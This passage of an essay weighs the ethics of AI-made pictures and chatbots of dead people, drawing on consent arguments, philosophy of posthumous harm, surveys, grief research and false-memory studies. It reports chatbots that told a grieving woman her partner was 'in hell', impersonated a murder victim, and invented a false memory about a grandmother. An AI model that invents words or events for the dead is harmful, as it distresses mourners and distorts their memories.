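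Much of the danger of an invented scene comes from presenting it as a surprise. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, count mutual consent among the features of an acceptable re-creation. They warn, though without data, that a friend's "surprise" could be traumatic for somebody who had a bad relationship with the dead person. The friend may well not know about that relationship, since a bride can speak fondly of her father for years without telling anyone what he was like at home.

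The made-up numbers from the permissive argument can help here. An unwelcome picture did four times as much harm as a welcome one did good. Suppose also that surprise makes a welcome picture half as good again, that being asked costs the mourner a tenth of the good of a welcome picture, and that she answers correctly nine times in ten. If *p* is the chance that she would be glad of the picture, then on average

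surprising her is worth 1.5*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and

asking her first is worth 0.9*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) − 0.1.

The 0.4 is included because one in ten of the mourners who would hate the picture says yes by mistake. On these figures, surprising her is better only if *p* is above about 83 per cent. If the surprise added nothing, the friend would have to be about 95 per cent sure. Other figures would change the threshold, but a husband of thirty years will often be confident enough to meet it, while a colleague who met the bride last spring will not.

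Asking also reminds the mourner of her loss. This does little harm when a friend asks, because the bride has very likely thought about her father while planning the wedding, and a question is easier to bear than a picture of him. Social pressure is a bigger problem. She can tell from the question that her friend is keen on the idea, and she may say yes to avoid hurting him, much as Rebecca kept talking to the bot out of guilt. He can make it easier for her to refuse by asking before he starts on the picture.

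For strangers such as fans, the principle has to mean that the answer is no unless the family has invited such things, rather than that everybody should ask. One polite letter to Qiao's parents would have done little damage, but a thousand fans asking in turn whether they would like a video of their dead son would have been a torment.

Defenders of the permissive view point out that the mourner may also get the answer wrong. She may turn down a picture she would have loved, as the Malaysian widow might have done if her son had described his clip to her beforehand.

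But agreement is useful even when it poorly predicts how the mourner will feel, because she knows what is coming and can choose when to see the picture and whether to have someone with her. One of Zhang's clients, whose boyfriend had died suddenly two years earlier, asked for a video call to say goodbye to him properly. She cried as soon as she saw his face, but she had chosen the call and knew it wasn't really him. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska add that people should be able to withdraw at any point. For pictures, this means that agreement to one doesn't cover the next, or an animated version of the first.

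Mourners also disagree with one another, as Rebecca and Simon did over the bot of their father. If the bride agrees to a picture and her friend props it up at the reception, her mother, the man's widow, will see it too, and the bride can't agree on her mother's behalf. The simplest remedy is for the friend to give the picture to the bride in private and let her decide who else sees it. That doesn't settle what should happen when relatives argue openly about a picture, but it avoids surprising them all with it at once.

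### Asking for less than a yes

A requester can avoid some of these drawbacks by asking somebody close to the mourner instead of getting her explicit agreement. The bride's husband could tell the friend whether she would like the picture, and it would still be a surprise. The choice of person matters, because the obvious one to ask is the bride's mother, and the question could upset her more than the picture would upset the bride.

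A relative can only say what the mourner would probably like, and may have other concerns. Sun sent his video to his aunt before he showed it to his grandmother, but he wanted his aunt to check the quality. In Shandong, the relatives' agreement replaced the mother's. An assistant that treats "her family is fine with it" as sufficient would have accepted it there too.

The friend could also make the picture first, then tell the bride about it and let her decide whether to look. With a printed picture, the envelope gives her that choice. On a phone, the friend should describe the picture in words and send the file only if she asks for it. He should say whether it is a restored photograph or an invented scene, and whether it moves or speaks, since someone may welcome a still picture but dread hearing the voice. He should also tell her that she needn't reply, and not follow up if she doesn't,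 whereas Stay wrote to Simon again when he didn't answer.

This arrangement keeps most of the surprise, and the bride decides about a particular picture instead of an idea. It still puts some pressure on her. Once she knows the picture exists, she may keep wondering about it, or open it because her friend went to so much trouble. How much the arrangement helps also depends on whether a picture is easier to bear when the mourner has chosen to see it, which is a question for research.

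Sometimes the mourner has already said what she wants. "I wish Dad were in this one" is weak evidence that she wants a picture made, because people say such things out of grief. If the bride saw a cousin's composite photograph and said she would love one like it, her friend has something close to her agreement and can surprise her with a fairly clear conscience. A refusal also counts, even if she made it years ago or as a joke. So before an assistant adds a dead man to a wedding photograph, it could ask the friend whether the bride has ever said anything about pictures like this. If he can't think of anything, he can still ask her husband.

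## The view that the dead person should have agreed

On the third view, an assistant should make a picture of a dead person only if that person gave permission while alive. The bride's husband can say whether she would like the picture, but not whether her father would have. Zelda Williams drew on the same idea when she objected to people re-creating actors who, like her father, could no longer consent. Permission may not be enough, since Henry gave his to the imaginary service Stay and his daughter still ended up exhausted. But people who hold this view think nobody else's permission can replace the dead person's.

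### How anyone could wrong the dead

The oldest objection comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that death is nothing to us because once it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, the bride's father can't mind what her friend does with his snapshot. A man whose friends secretly betray him is badly off even if he never finds out, but this example does little to answer Epicurus because the betrayed man still exists. The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre, in *Speaking of the Dead*, considers a dead person's ignorance much less important than the fact that there is no longer anyone to wrong.

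In the 1970s the American philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested that a person's interests can outlive them. He imagined an enemy who forges documents after Feinberg's death to convince his widow and colleagues that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist. The forger would damage Feinberg's interest in a good name, although Feinberg would never know. Feinberg compared this to a libel that spreads among strangers in a distant part of the country and never reaches its living victim. He asked why death should make a difference if the libel harms the living man.

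In his 1981 reply, Ernest Partridge accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that an interest has to matter to somebody, and that after a death nobody is left for it to matter to. "Nothing happens to the dead," as Scarre quotes him, and no later event can alter any moment of a finished life. Partridge therefore denied that the libel harms even the living man, if it never affects him. He admitted that this was hard to believe, and suspected that we resist it because we can't quite imagine a slander with no consequences.

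Three years later, George Pitcher, in *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, and Feinberg, in *Harm to Others*, argued that the victim is the living person, as he was before he died, so no interest has to exist without an owner. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023), in *Governing ghostbots*, quote Pitcher's claim that an event after death "makes it true that during the time before the person's death" he was harmed. Feinberg dated the harm from when the person began to care about the thing that would later go wrong.

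Scarre thinks this doesn't require the present to change the past. A student who fails an exam was studying for it in vain all along, though he couldn't have known it at the time. Similarly, a scientist who spends his career building a reputation for honesty is pursuing a project that will fail if, after his death, a jealous colleague persuades everyone that he cheated.

Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* tests Pitcher's account on the example of Mrs White, whose life centred on a business that fails after her death. It would be absurd to date the harm to the collapse, when she no longer exists. The article also argues that Pitcher's definition of harm is far too broad, because a teacher who marks fairly, or anyone who ends a relationship, sometimes acts against another person's interests.

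Partridge's followers disagree with Pitcher's about whether a life can go worse for someone when nothing in it is different. The exam example doesn't settle this, because the student lives to see his result. People have different intuitions about the question, and an assistant has to decide what to do before philosophers agree.

This view may not need to settle whether the dead have interests, at least where the dead person left clear wishes. Partridge thought that we should keep promises to the dead and carry out their wills, because living people rely on those practices when they plan for after their own deaths. Dorsey, in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, also holds that such wishes carry weight, though not because of the dead person's well-being or interests. So a father who said "don't ever do that to me" has a claim on his daughter's friends whether or not the dead have interests.

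A man who said nothing about such pictures has a weaker claim against them than one who refused. Pitcher and Feinberg hold that a picture harms him only if it defeats something he cared about, so a father who longed to be at the wedding isn't harmed by appearing in a picture of it. Scarre accepts that slander can't harm a person who never cared what others would say after his death, though he thinks, following Kant, that it may still wrong him. Pitcher and Feinberg's account therefore supports a right to refuse much better than a rule that silence means no. Defenders of that rule must also claim that people have an interest in deciding about their own likeness, whatever they would have decided.

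The interests of the living can outweigh even a wish the dead person really had. *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead* (Blog of the APA, 2017) points out that a widow may remarry although she promised her dying husband she wouldn't, and that company leaders don't feel bound by their founders' preferences. But we do give people great power over their money after death. A wish about one's own face seems to fall somewhere between these cases. It concerns the dead man more than his wife's second marriage does, but honoring it can also deprive a daughter of something that would have done him no harm.

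### Permission, falsehood and use

People who say that a picture wrongs the dead may mean that nobody had permission, that the picture misrepresents the person, or that it uses the person for somebody else's purposes. These complaints often come together, as they did with a Character.AI chatbot that impersonated Jennifer Crecente, a young murder victim. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) cites the chatbot as a case of use without consent. Character.AI acknowledged a breach of its policies only after a public outcry. But a picture can be open to only one of these complaints.

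The objection about permission is the only one that clearly applies to restoring a photograph. The grandmother's late husband never agreed to let his grandson upload his portrait to an AI company. But he sat for the portrait, and he must have expected his wife to keep it and perhaps have it repaired. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read his diary after his death and still object to an AI that writes new statements from it in his name. Similarly, permission to take a photograph covers repairing it quite easily and animating a smile less easily, and it is hard to see how it could cover making the person give a speech.

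Misrepresentation is mainly a problem for invented material. Scarre's example is Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus*, which portrayed the composer Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer. If the model redraws the nose badly in a restored portrait, the likeness is wrong, but nobody will think worse of the man. The wedding picture is false, since the bride's father wasn't there, but every guest knows that. A grandchild who doesn't know might later find it in an album and be misled, but a note on the back would prevent that.

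Invented speech is harder to excuse. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues mention Christi Angel in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (2026). She used a chatbot to talk to her dead partner, Cameroun, and it told her that he was "in hell", which greatly distressed her as a practising Christian. They also report the philosopher Fabry's argument that prior consent doesn't remove this problem, because a re-creation based on too few traces of a person's life may misrepresent even someone who agreed to it. Even if the dead singer had signed a form welcoming every kind of tribute, a fan's script about his peace of mind would still be guesswork.

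The third complaint depends on what the picture is for. An insurance company that puts a faithfully restored photograph of somebody's grandfather in an advertisement is using him, even though it has invented nothing. Making the dead person speak is more serious, because it turns them into an advocate. Spitale and Germani borrow the word "puppetry" for prompting a bot to say things the real person would never have agreed to say.

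Most husbands would have wanted their widows to be consoled, even though a sceptic could object that this is also somebody else's purpose. That is why the complaint seems forced when made against the grandson, but not when made against the maker of the conspiracy video of Robin Williams.

Purposes can also change. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, campaign for gun control. They first used an AI version of their son in private, to hear his voice again. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public. His parents may know better than anyone what he would have said about guns, but even if he would gladly have comforted his mother, he might not have wanted to give interviews.

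### Refusing in advance

Edwards and Harbinja, legal scholars at British universities, have argued since 2013 that privacy should not end at death, as it does in most legal systems. In *Governing ghostbots*, written with McVey, they apply the argument to re-creations of the dead. They base their case on autonomy, arguing that nobody should have to "live on" against their will now that people leave behind enough messages, photographs and recordings for a company to imitate them. They also draw on Davey, another legal scholar, who argues that part of the harm occurs before death, because someone who expects strangers to go through his secrets may live more guardedly.

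If a woman cares what others will do with her face and voice after she dies, a reliable way to refuse benefits her while she is alive, because she can feel relieved about it. This argument doesn't depend on Pitcher's metaphysics, and Partridge could accept that much.

Harbinja and colleagues propose a "do not bot me" clause. A person would put the refusal in a will, or record it with an online platform that lets users say what should happen to their accounts after death. It would bind everyone unless there were evidence of a contrary public interest. The refusals could go into a searchable register. Companies would have to check it before re-creating anyone, and would face civil or even criminal penalties for ignoring a veto. The register would help because the executor who should enforce the clause may be the relative who wants the bot.

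Some people want such a veto. Franz Kafka tried and failed to have his unfinished works destroyed. The novelist Terry Pratchett wanted the same, and a steamroller crushed the hard disk that held his. In January 2023 the American writer Colette Shade responded to a service that re-creates the dead by tweeting that she was writing a will "so no one can do this to me". But Morse and Birnhack, whose research Harbinja and colleagues discuss, found that most people who say they want to protect their data after death don't use the tools for doing so.

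The register would also be harder to use for pictures than for chatbots. A firm that builds a chatbot of a particular woman knows whom it is re-creating, but an assistant that receives a snapshot and the words "add him on the left" doesn't know who the man is. To check the register, it would have to run face recognition on every snapshot that users upload, including those of living people, which would itself intrude on privacy. When a fan asks for the dead singer by name, the assistant can simply look up the name. A register would therefore protect famous people best, unless the assistant also asked requesters for a name and they answered truthfully.

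It is also unclear how much a refusal should cover. Harbinja and colleagues count Deep Nostalgia's moving portraits among their "ghostbots", even though MyHeritage deliberately left out speech. Someone who writes "do not bot me" is probably thinking of a talking imitation, and may not object to an animated photograph, let alone a restored one. A useful form would ask about each of these separately.

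### Private and public re-creations

Hatherley and colleagues defend a use of re-creations that hardly anyone besides the patient and therapist would see. They describe a man in his twenties, Eric, whose mother has died of cancer. Using a chatbot of her becomes therapy when his therapist recommends it, asks him to keep a journal of how the conversations leave him feeling, and goes through the journal with him at the next session. Building one by himself isn't therapy, even if it comforts him. They think the therapeutic use could in principle help patients, and they don't regard the dead person's lack of consent as a decisive objection.

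Opponents' strongest argument is that grief therapists already do something similar. In the empty chair exercise, a patient talks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, then answers as that person. Art therapists ask patients to draw the person who has died. Nobody thinks the therapist needs the dead person's permission for either exercise, and it would be odd to require it when software does part of the work.

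This suggests a weaker standard for private re-creations than for public ones, justified by the privacy rather than by the clinic. A therapist can screen patients and step in when one of them stops treating the chatbot as fiction, but those safeguards protect Eric and do little for his mother. Privacy protects her, because her reputation can't suffer among people who never see the chatbot and nobody can use it to sell anything. A gift that the bride opens alone is also private. But the bride has no therapist to protect her, and her friend can't promise that the picture will stay private once she has it.

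### What people say about consent

In an August 2023 survey experiment on consent, 222 American adults from online panels read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to "resurrect" her as a "virtual android" that imitates her appearance and way of thinking, but they don't know what she would have wanted. Respondents rated how acceptable this was for society on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming her parents agreed. Next, they said what they would want in Catherine's place and in her parents' place. Finally, half learned that Catherine had approved of the idea while alive and half that she had opposed it, and all rated it again.

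| Situation | Acceptable, or would agree | Neutral | Unacceptable, or would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her parents agree | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| She had approved | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| She had opposed it | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Respondent in Catherine's place | 27.9% | 13.5% | 58.6% |
| Respondent in her parents' place | 16.7% | 17.1% | 66.2% |

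Catherine's own wishes made far more difference than her parents' did. Almost nobody was in favour when she had refused, which supports a firm rule against overriding a known objection. A quarter of the people who learned that she had approved still found the android unacceptable.

The results are less helpful for pictures. An android that thinks like Catherine is much stranger than a photograph, and the first two questions included the instruction to answer "considering major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which probably pushed people towards disapproval. The final comparison had just over a hundred people in each group and no control group that learned nothing new, so it can't separate the effect of approval from that of refusal. The friends also wanted the android for themselves, and the survey had no question about giving one to somebody else.

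*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (Arbel and Lopez, 2025) reports a later nationwide survey of Americans that distinguished between purposes. Respondents broadly supported educational uses and memorials that the family controls, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because people may dislike the idea of an android in the abstract and still accept that a family can decide how to remember its own dead. They also seem to care a lot about the third complaint, which a question about consent alone can't measure.

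### When the dead person said nothing

The strict version of the view is hard to put into practice because hardly anyone leaves instructions. Katie Sheehan, a wealth strategist who reviews estate plans every day, says in Ars Technica's *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost* that the question of AI re-creations never comes up in her work, and that she has "not seen any documents drafted to date" that deal with it. Robin Williams, who had planned for the use of his likeness, was an exception. People who died before these tools existed could hardly have agreed to them, so a strict rule would stop the grandson from repairing his grandfather's portrait and would prevent repairs to nearly every other old photograph.

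The survey about Catherine included a simple model of this problem. Each person gains or loses some amount *b* from being re-created, and recording a wish takes an amount *e* of time and trouble. People record their consent only if *b* is greater than *e*, and their refusal only if *b* is less than −*e*. Everyone in between gets the default. If *e* is large, as Sheehan's experience suggests, the default applies to almost everyone.

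Suppose a thousand people feel as the respondents did about their own re-creation, and one in fifty records a wish. About 279 would agree to become an android and 586 would object. Requiring recorded consent would wrongly prevent the re-creation of about 273 willing people. Requiring only the absence of a recorded objection would allow about 574 people to be re-created against their wishes. If the two mistakes are equally bad, requiring recorded consent is the better rule, which was also the study's tentative preference.

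For a repaired portrait, the same arithmetic favours the permissive rule. If only 50 people in a thousand would mind, the strict rule would block about 931 repairs that the dead person would have been happy with, while the permissive rule would allow 49 that they wouldn't. The figure of 50 is a guess, but it would have to be roughly ten times as high for the strict rule to do better. The model also includes what relatives gain, and a widow gains more from her husband's portrait than he is likely to lose. So the default should depend on the kind of picture, and anyone who rejects the strict rule for portraits needs an alternative.

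The decision could depend on what the dead person would have wanted. The bride's friend would ask whether her father would have enjoyed being in the picture, and a friend who knew him well might have a good idea. But mourners, and people who want to please them, tend to believe that the dead wanted whatever would be comforting now. Chris Pelkey's family wanted him to speak for himself at the sentencing of his killer, but somebody had to decide that he would express forgiveness. Presumed wishes are also less useful as a guide when a small child has died, because the child may never have had a view about such things. The cruelty of captioning a dead toddler's photograph is much easier to explain by its effect on the parents.

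Arbel and Lopez want courts to presume that any dead person would have allowed relatives to use their data for memorials and education, unless there is evidence to the contrary, and to bar other uses without explicit consent. This fits the grandson's case well. The bride's friend isn't a relative, so he would presumably need the family's support, and the presumption wouldn't help a fan who had never met them. It is less suited to speech, since a family memorial can attribute false words to a dead person as easily as an advertisement can.

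Another fallback is to help unless somebody knows of an objection. This rule is simple, and it respects people such as Colette Shade who have made their wishes public. But it favours requesters who know very little. A son may remember his father saying that he hated being photographed, while a stranger can truthfully say he has never heard of an objection. The rule works better if it applies only to requesters who would probably have heard one. To check this, an assistant could ask the requester how he knew the dead man and whether the man ever talked about pictures of himself.

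The third fallback limits re-creations to what the person did in life. Spitale and Germani mention that an avatar could be limited to a person's recorded words, as Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father is. Applied strictly to pictures, this allows a restoration but rules out the wedding scene, even if the father would have loved to be there. A looser version would allow the kinds of things he used to do, so a man who danced at every family wedding could be shown at this one. But somebody then has to judge what was typical of him, which brings back the guesswork about his wishes.

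Even real words can mislead in a new setting. If the singer once told an interviewer that he had finally found peace, a fan could play that sentence to the singer's parents as though it were about his death. The limit is still most useful for speech, where guesses about a dead person's wishes are least reliable. For the portrait, it should be enough that the grandson knows of no objection. The wedding picture needs somebody who knew the bride's father well enough to say he would have wanted to be in it, and her friend may have met him only once.

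## Whether new pictures of the dead help mourners

For much of the twentieth century, grief researchers would probably have advised against adding a bride's dead father to her wedding photograph. They thought mourners recovered in stages and eventually detached themselves from the dead, so a new picture of him could only hold her back. Klass, Silverman and Nickman challenged this view in 1996 with the theory of continuing bonds. Researchers who see promise in AI versions of the dead now often cite that theory in support.

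People kept such bonds long before anyone had a theory of them. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* (Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen, 2022) repeats two of Klass's examples. In Japanese Buddhism the dead join the family's spirits and stay within reach of the living, and Jewish families remember their dead with prayers and a lit candle. *Still With Me?* (Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues, 2022) lists everyday forms of the bond, such as telling stories about the dead, keeping their things and looking at photographs of them. The grandmother's mended portrait fits easily into that list.

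But a bond can be common without being good for the person who has it. The psychologist Nigel Field and his colleagues tried to distinguish helpful bonds from harmful ones. A widow with an *internalized* bond draws on her husband as an example or a source of comfort, perhaps by thinking about what he would have advised. If her bond is *externalized*, she senses him as if he were present, and may mistake a stranger in the street for him or a noise downstairs for his voice.

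Field's reasoning came from attachment theory, which began as an account of how small children rely on their parents. A secure child can draw comfort from the thought of a parent who is out of the room, and a mourner can draw comfort from the thought of someone who has died in a similar way. But a mourner who keeps expecting the dead person to walk in has not fully accepted the death. Field therefore expected internalized bonds to help people recover and externalized bonds to accompany grief that does not ease.

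### Measuring a bond

Field's group developed the Continuing Bonds Scale, a list of 16 statements about the past month. People mark how often each was true of them, from "not at all" to "constantly". Ten statements measure internalized bonds, such as one about how the dead person helped make the mourner who she is. The other six measure externalized bonds, such as "I imagined that the deceased might suddenly appear as though still alive."

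Most people report internalized bonds much more than externalized ones. Martínez-Esquivel, Muñoz-Rojas and García-Hernández (2023), in *Continuing bonds in men grieving a loved one*, gave a Spanish version of the questionnaire to 170 men in Costa Rica, with answers running from 1 ("not at all") to 4. The men averaged about 2.5 on the internalized statements and 1.3 on the externalized ones. The 14 men whose loss was more than twenty years old scored about as high on internalized bonds as men bereaved a year or two before. The study compared different men, so it can't show how any one man's bond changed, but they don't seem to have detached from the dead as mourners were once advised to.

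It is hard to say where an AI picture belongs in this scheme. The externalized statements mostly describe mistakes about reality, and a bride who knows that her friend made the picture on his phone isn't making one. But a picture can make the dead person feel present even to someone who knows it isn't real. Alison Cope felt that she could reach into the video and bring her son back, and the photographer's mother in Malaysia said the clip was like seeing her husband again. A restored portrait probably has less of this effect than a video with a voice. The same picture could also support either kind of bond, since one widow might look at it and remember her husband's advice while another listens for him at the door.

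### What the questionnaires found

Hopf and colleagues tested Field's prediction in Germany. Between May and October 2020 they recruited people through online grief forums, funeral homes, bereavement groups and hospices, and 364 of them completed the scale. About a third had lost a child and a quarter had lost a parent. Participants also filled in two other questionnaires. One measured complicated grief, an older and broader label for grief that stays intense and disabling. The other measured personal growth, the changes for the better that people notice after a terrible event, such as feeling able to do better things with their lives.

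Field's theory predicts that externalized bonds will go mainly with grief symptoms and internalized bonds mainly with growth. Hopf and colleagues found these correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Internalized bonds | Externalized bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Grief symptoms, women | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Grief symptoms, men | 0.58 | 0.31 (could be chance) |
| Personal growth, everyone | 0.17 | 0.18 |

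Both kinds of bond were associated with more grief and slightly more growth. Among the women, who made up 90 per cent of the sample, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable. The high figure for men comes from only 35 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Some findings did separate the two kinds of bond. People who had lost someone to a violent death, or who felt responsible for the death, reported more externalized bonds but no more internalized ones. These differences were small, and the Costa Rican study found none by cause of death, although very few of its men had lost someone to homicide or suicide. The distinction is also somewhat uncertain. Hopf and colleagues kept a model with two kinds of bond because it made more sense to them, but it fitted the German answers only moderately well, and a model with three kinds fitted better.

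These numbers give little support to critics of AI pictures who argue that anything encouraging a sense of the dead person's presence is harmful, or to defenders who argue that pictures strengthen mourners' bond with the dead and that this bond heals.

### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

Suppose a widow scores high on both bonds and grief. Thinking about her husband every day may be prolonging her grief. But strong grief may instead be causing the daily thoughts, in which case the bond is a symptom, or even something that helps her cope. Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit either explanation because they questioned everyone only once.

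She may also have been very close to him. When a couple was close, the survivor keeps a stronger bond and grieves more, and this alone could produce the correlation. If closeness correlated with both the bond and grief at, to use a made-up figure, 0.6, and nothing else connected them, bonds and grief would still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is about the correlation found among the German women. Hopf and colleagues note that in the study that introduced the two subscales, closeness accounted for a substantial part of the link between bonds and grief.

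The questionnaires also overlap. The one for complicated grief includes statements about seeing the dead person or hearing their voice, so someone with strong externalized bonds scores higher on grief almost by definition.

Hopf and colleagues suggest that an externalized bond may be a normal early reaction to shock that later becomes internalized. If so, a talking video might be unsuitable for a mourner in the first month but harmless ten years later. Kim Kardashian received a hologram of her father 17 years after his death. To test the idea, researchers would have to question the same mourners repeatedly, starting soon after the loss.

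An experiment would show more directly whether pictures help mourners. Researchers could recruit mourners who want a picture, give one to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the rest six months later, and compare the two groups' grief before the second group gets theirs. They would need nearly 800 people to detect a small benefit reliably. The result would apply only to mourners who wanted a picture, and the bride may not be one of them.

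### What mourners say about their bonds

Interviews can show what a bond feels like, which the correlations can't. Goodall and colleagues reviewed research on people who had lost someone to suicide, as the families of Robin Williams and Qiao Renliang did. They found 15 studies of 12 groups of people. The two quantitative studies were poor in quality because they relied on selected samples and self-reports, while the 13 interview and survey studies were fair.

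Most of these mourners valued the bond and worked to keep it by building online memorials, visiting places the dead person had liked and writing to them. In one of the two poor-quality studies, 63 per cent of participants reported a spiritual experience of the dead person, such as a dream or a feeling of presence. Three-quarters called these experiences helpful and about 5 per cent called them harmful. Field's theory gives us reason to be suspicious of a felt presence. These findings don't refute it, since an experience can be comforting at the time and still slow a person's recovery over a year.

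The bad experiences were mostly ones the mourner couldn't control, such as having an intrusive thought or unexpectedly learning something about the dead person that didn't fit her idea of him. An invented scene made by somebody else could easily be outside her control too, though none of these studies was about AI pictures.

The review also gives a reason to be careful with the fan's video for the singer's parents. Soon after a suicide, some relatives wanted to join the person who had died, or to understand what that person had gone through. The wish usually faded with time. A video in which a dead son says he is at peace could reach his parents during that period, and a fan who doesn't know the family can't tell whether it will.

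### People who talk to AI versions of their dead

A few researchers have watched or interviewed people using AI versions of the dead. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers aged 22 to 50. Each volunteer chose one dead relative or friend, described that person's character and way of talking, and then spent about twenty minutes typing messages to each of two AI versions. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips") and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). Behind the scenes, a researcher passed messages to and from GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies, so each answer took a minute or more.

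The volunteers mostly liked the chatbot, and many preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. One woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". Another thanked the chatbot for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. The first author, who had lost a sister, had expected people to find the experience creepy, but he told the University of Colorado Boulder that he was "completely wrong".

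The mourners cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man's conversation was spoiled by a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used, even though the chatbot had the stepfather's background right. A woman whose grandmother used to talk at her rather than with her found the detached narrator more lifelike. Pictures may work similarly. A widow might forgive a picture that showed her husband in a jacket he never owned, but be upset if he was standing in a way that wasn't his. A friend who had met him twice would get the jacket right but wouldn't know how he stood.

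The volunteers also worried about dependence on the chatbot, though more for other people than for themselves. One thought her brother, who was still asking how their grandmother could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an answer.

The press has covered this study widely. Hulick (2026) reported it for Science News in July in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, and Smithsonian Magazine followed with *Would You Chat With an AI Ghost of a Deceased Loved One?* Both articles describe the same 16 people, who had one supervised session each. Nobody measured their grief before or afterwards.

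Li and Lan (2026) studied longer use in *Remember You*, interviewing 26 people in China who had talked to an AI version of a dead person for between one month and two years, mostly on Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. Most said it had relieved them. One woman felt guilty because she had sometimes thought her suffering grandmother would be better off dead. Talking to the AI grandmother felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Another woman called her chatbot a crutch that could support her for a moment.

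The mourners in Li and Lan's study did much of the work of making the chatbots convincing. They picked which memories to type in and left out family secrets. When the chatbot sounded wrong, they corrected it. One woman told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." One man decided the AI's lapses were natural because his uncle had been old. Li and Lan recruited participants on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, so those who had tried a chatbot and hated it were probably less likely to take part.

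Mourners who use these tools may also be rare. Xygkou and She had so much trouble finding some to interview for an earlier study that Xygkou concluded there weren't many, according to Popular Science's *Do ‘griefbots’ help mourners deal with loss?*. Cheap general-purpose chatbots have since made it easier to use AI this way.

It also matters who died. Of the 42 people in the two 2026 studies, 23 were talking to a grandparent. One had lost a boyfriend, and nobody had lost a husband, wife or child, so we should be slow to assume that a widow or the parents of a dead singer would find the same comfort. The bride's situation is closer to that of the four people who had lost their fathers.

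More importantly, all 42 chose the experience, which the bride would not have done, and they could stop whenever they liked. They also used chatbots, usually in text alone. A mourner can correct a chatbot until it sounds like her father. If the smile in a finished picture is wrong, she has to accept it or ask her friend to try again, which she may be too polite to do. A picture also has advantages, since it can't converse and so gives her less to become dependent on. These studies are therefore encouraging about re-creations that are chosen, private and mostly verbal, but they offer only a little support for surprise pictures.

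One woman's experience suggests a harm that none of these studies measured. She used to talk to her father in her head, but after using a chatbot of him she found she couldn't. "It's almost like he lives in the Dadbot now", she says in The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot*. In Field's terms, she had exchanged an internalized bond for an external likeness. This is a single case, and a still picture is less likely to replace imagined conversations. But a new likeness joins the mental picture the mourner already has of the dead person, and may change it.

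### How pictures change memories

Memories of the dead are unreliable even without AI. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that she desperately wants to trust her memories of a dead loved one but can't. People partly rebuild an event each time they recall it, and anything they have seen or heard since can get into the new version.

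The classic experiment with pictures is Wade, Garry, Read and Lindsay's *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2002). The researchers asked relatives of 20 adults for childhood photographs and checked that none of the adults had ever been up in a hot-air balloon. Then they pasted each one, as a child, into a photograph of a balloon ride, much as the bride's friend would paste in her father. They interviewed each participant three times over one to two weeks about this picture and three real ones, and encouraged them to keep trying to remember. By the end, half of the participants reported at least some memory of the ride.

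Doctoring a photograph took some skill in 2002. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and their colleagues (2024) repeated the idea with AI in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people a set of images, then gave them an unrelated task. Next, one group of 50 saw the same images again, a second saw AI-edited versions, a third saw AI videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw AI videos made from the edited versions. Everyone then answered questions about the original images. The fourth group had about twice as many false memories as the first and was more confident in them.

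That result is worrying for animated pictures, because the editing changes what is in the scene and the movement seems to make the change more convincing. However, the participants were recalling images they had looked at once, a few minutes earlier. A widow has seen her husband's face thousands of times, so a clip of a few seconds is much less likely to alter her memory of his face than her memory of one afternoon in 1987.

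AI-written text can also distort people's memories. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno in which two AI systems wrote 20 summaries of short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the summaries left out the collision. When people who had watched a clip read a summary with a wrong detail, their memories shifted towards the error. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that introduced small errors into a conversation.

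This seems to have happened to one of the 26 Chinese users with a memory of a dead person. She showed the AI version of her grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot, speaking as her grandmother, replied that the day had been windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped the scarf round her grandmother's neck instead. Li and Lan report that she began to wonder, "did something like this really happen?" She couldn't remember it, and her grandmother, the only person who could have told her, was dead.

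In her case the photograph was real but the story about it was false. A real picture can make an invented event more believable. In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), Lindsay and colleagues found that students were much more likely to "remember" a school prank that never happened if they also saw a genuine class photograph from that year. So a restored portrait is harmless in itself but can mislead if the assistant makes up a cheerful caption about where the man was standing and why he was laughing.

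### Ward's argument

In November 2026 the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward published a paper about this danger, which she calls *mnemonic distortion*. It occurs when an AI system misrepresents a dead person and the error becomes part of how somebody remembers them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes her as saying that false material can "supplement, reshape, crowd out and, at worst, supplant" what was there before.

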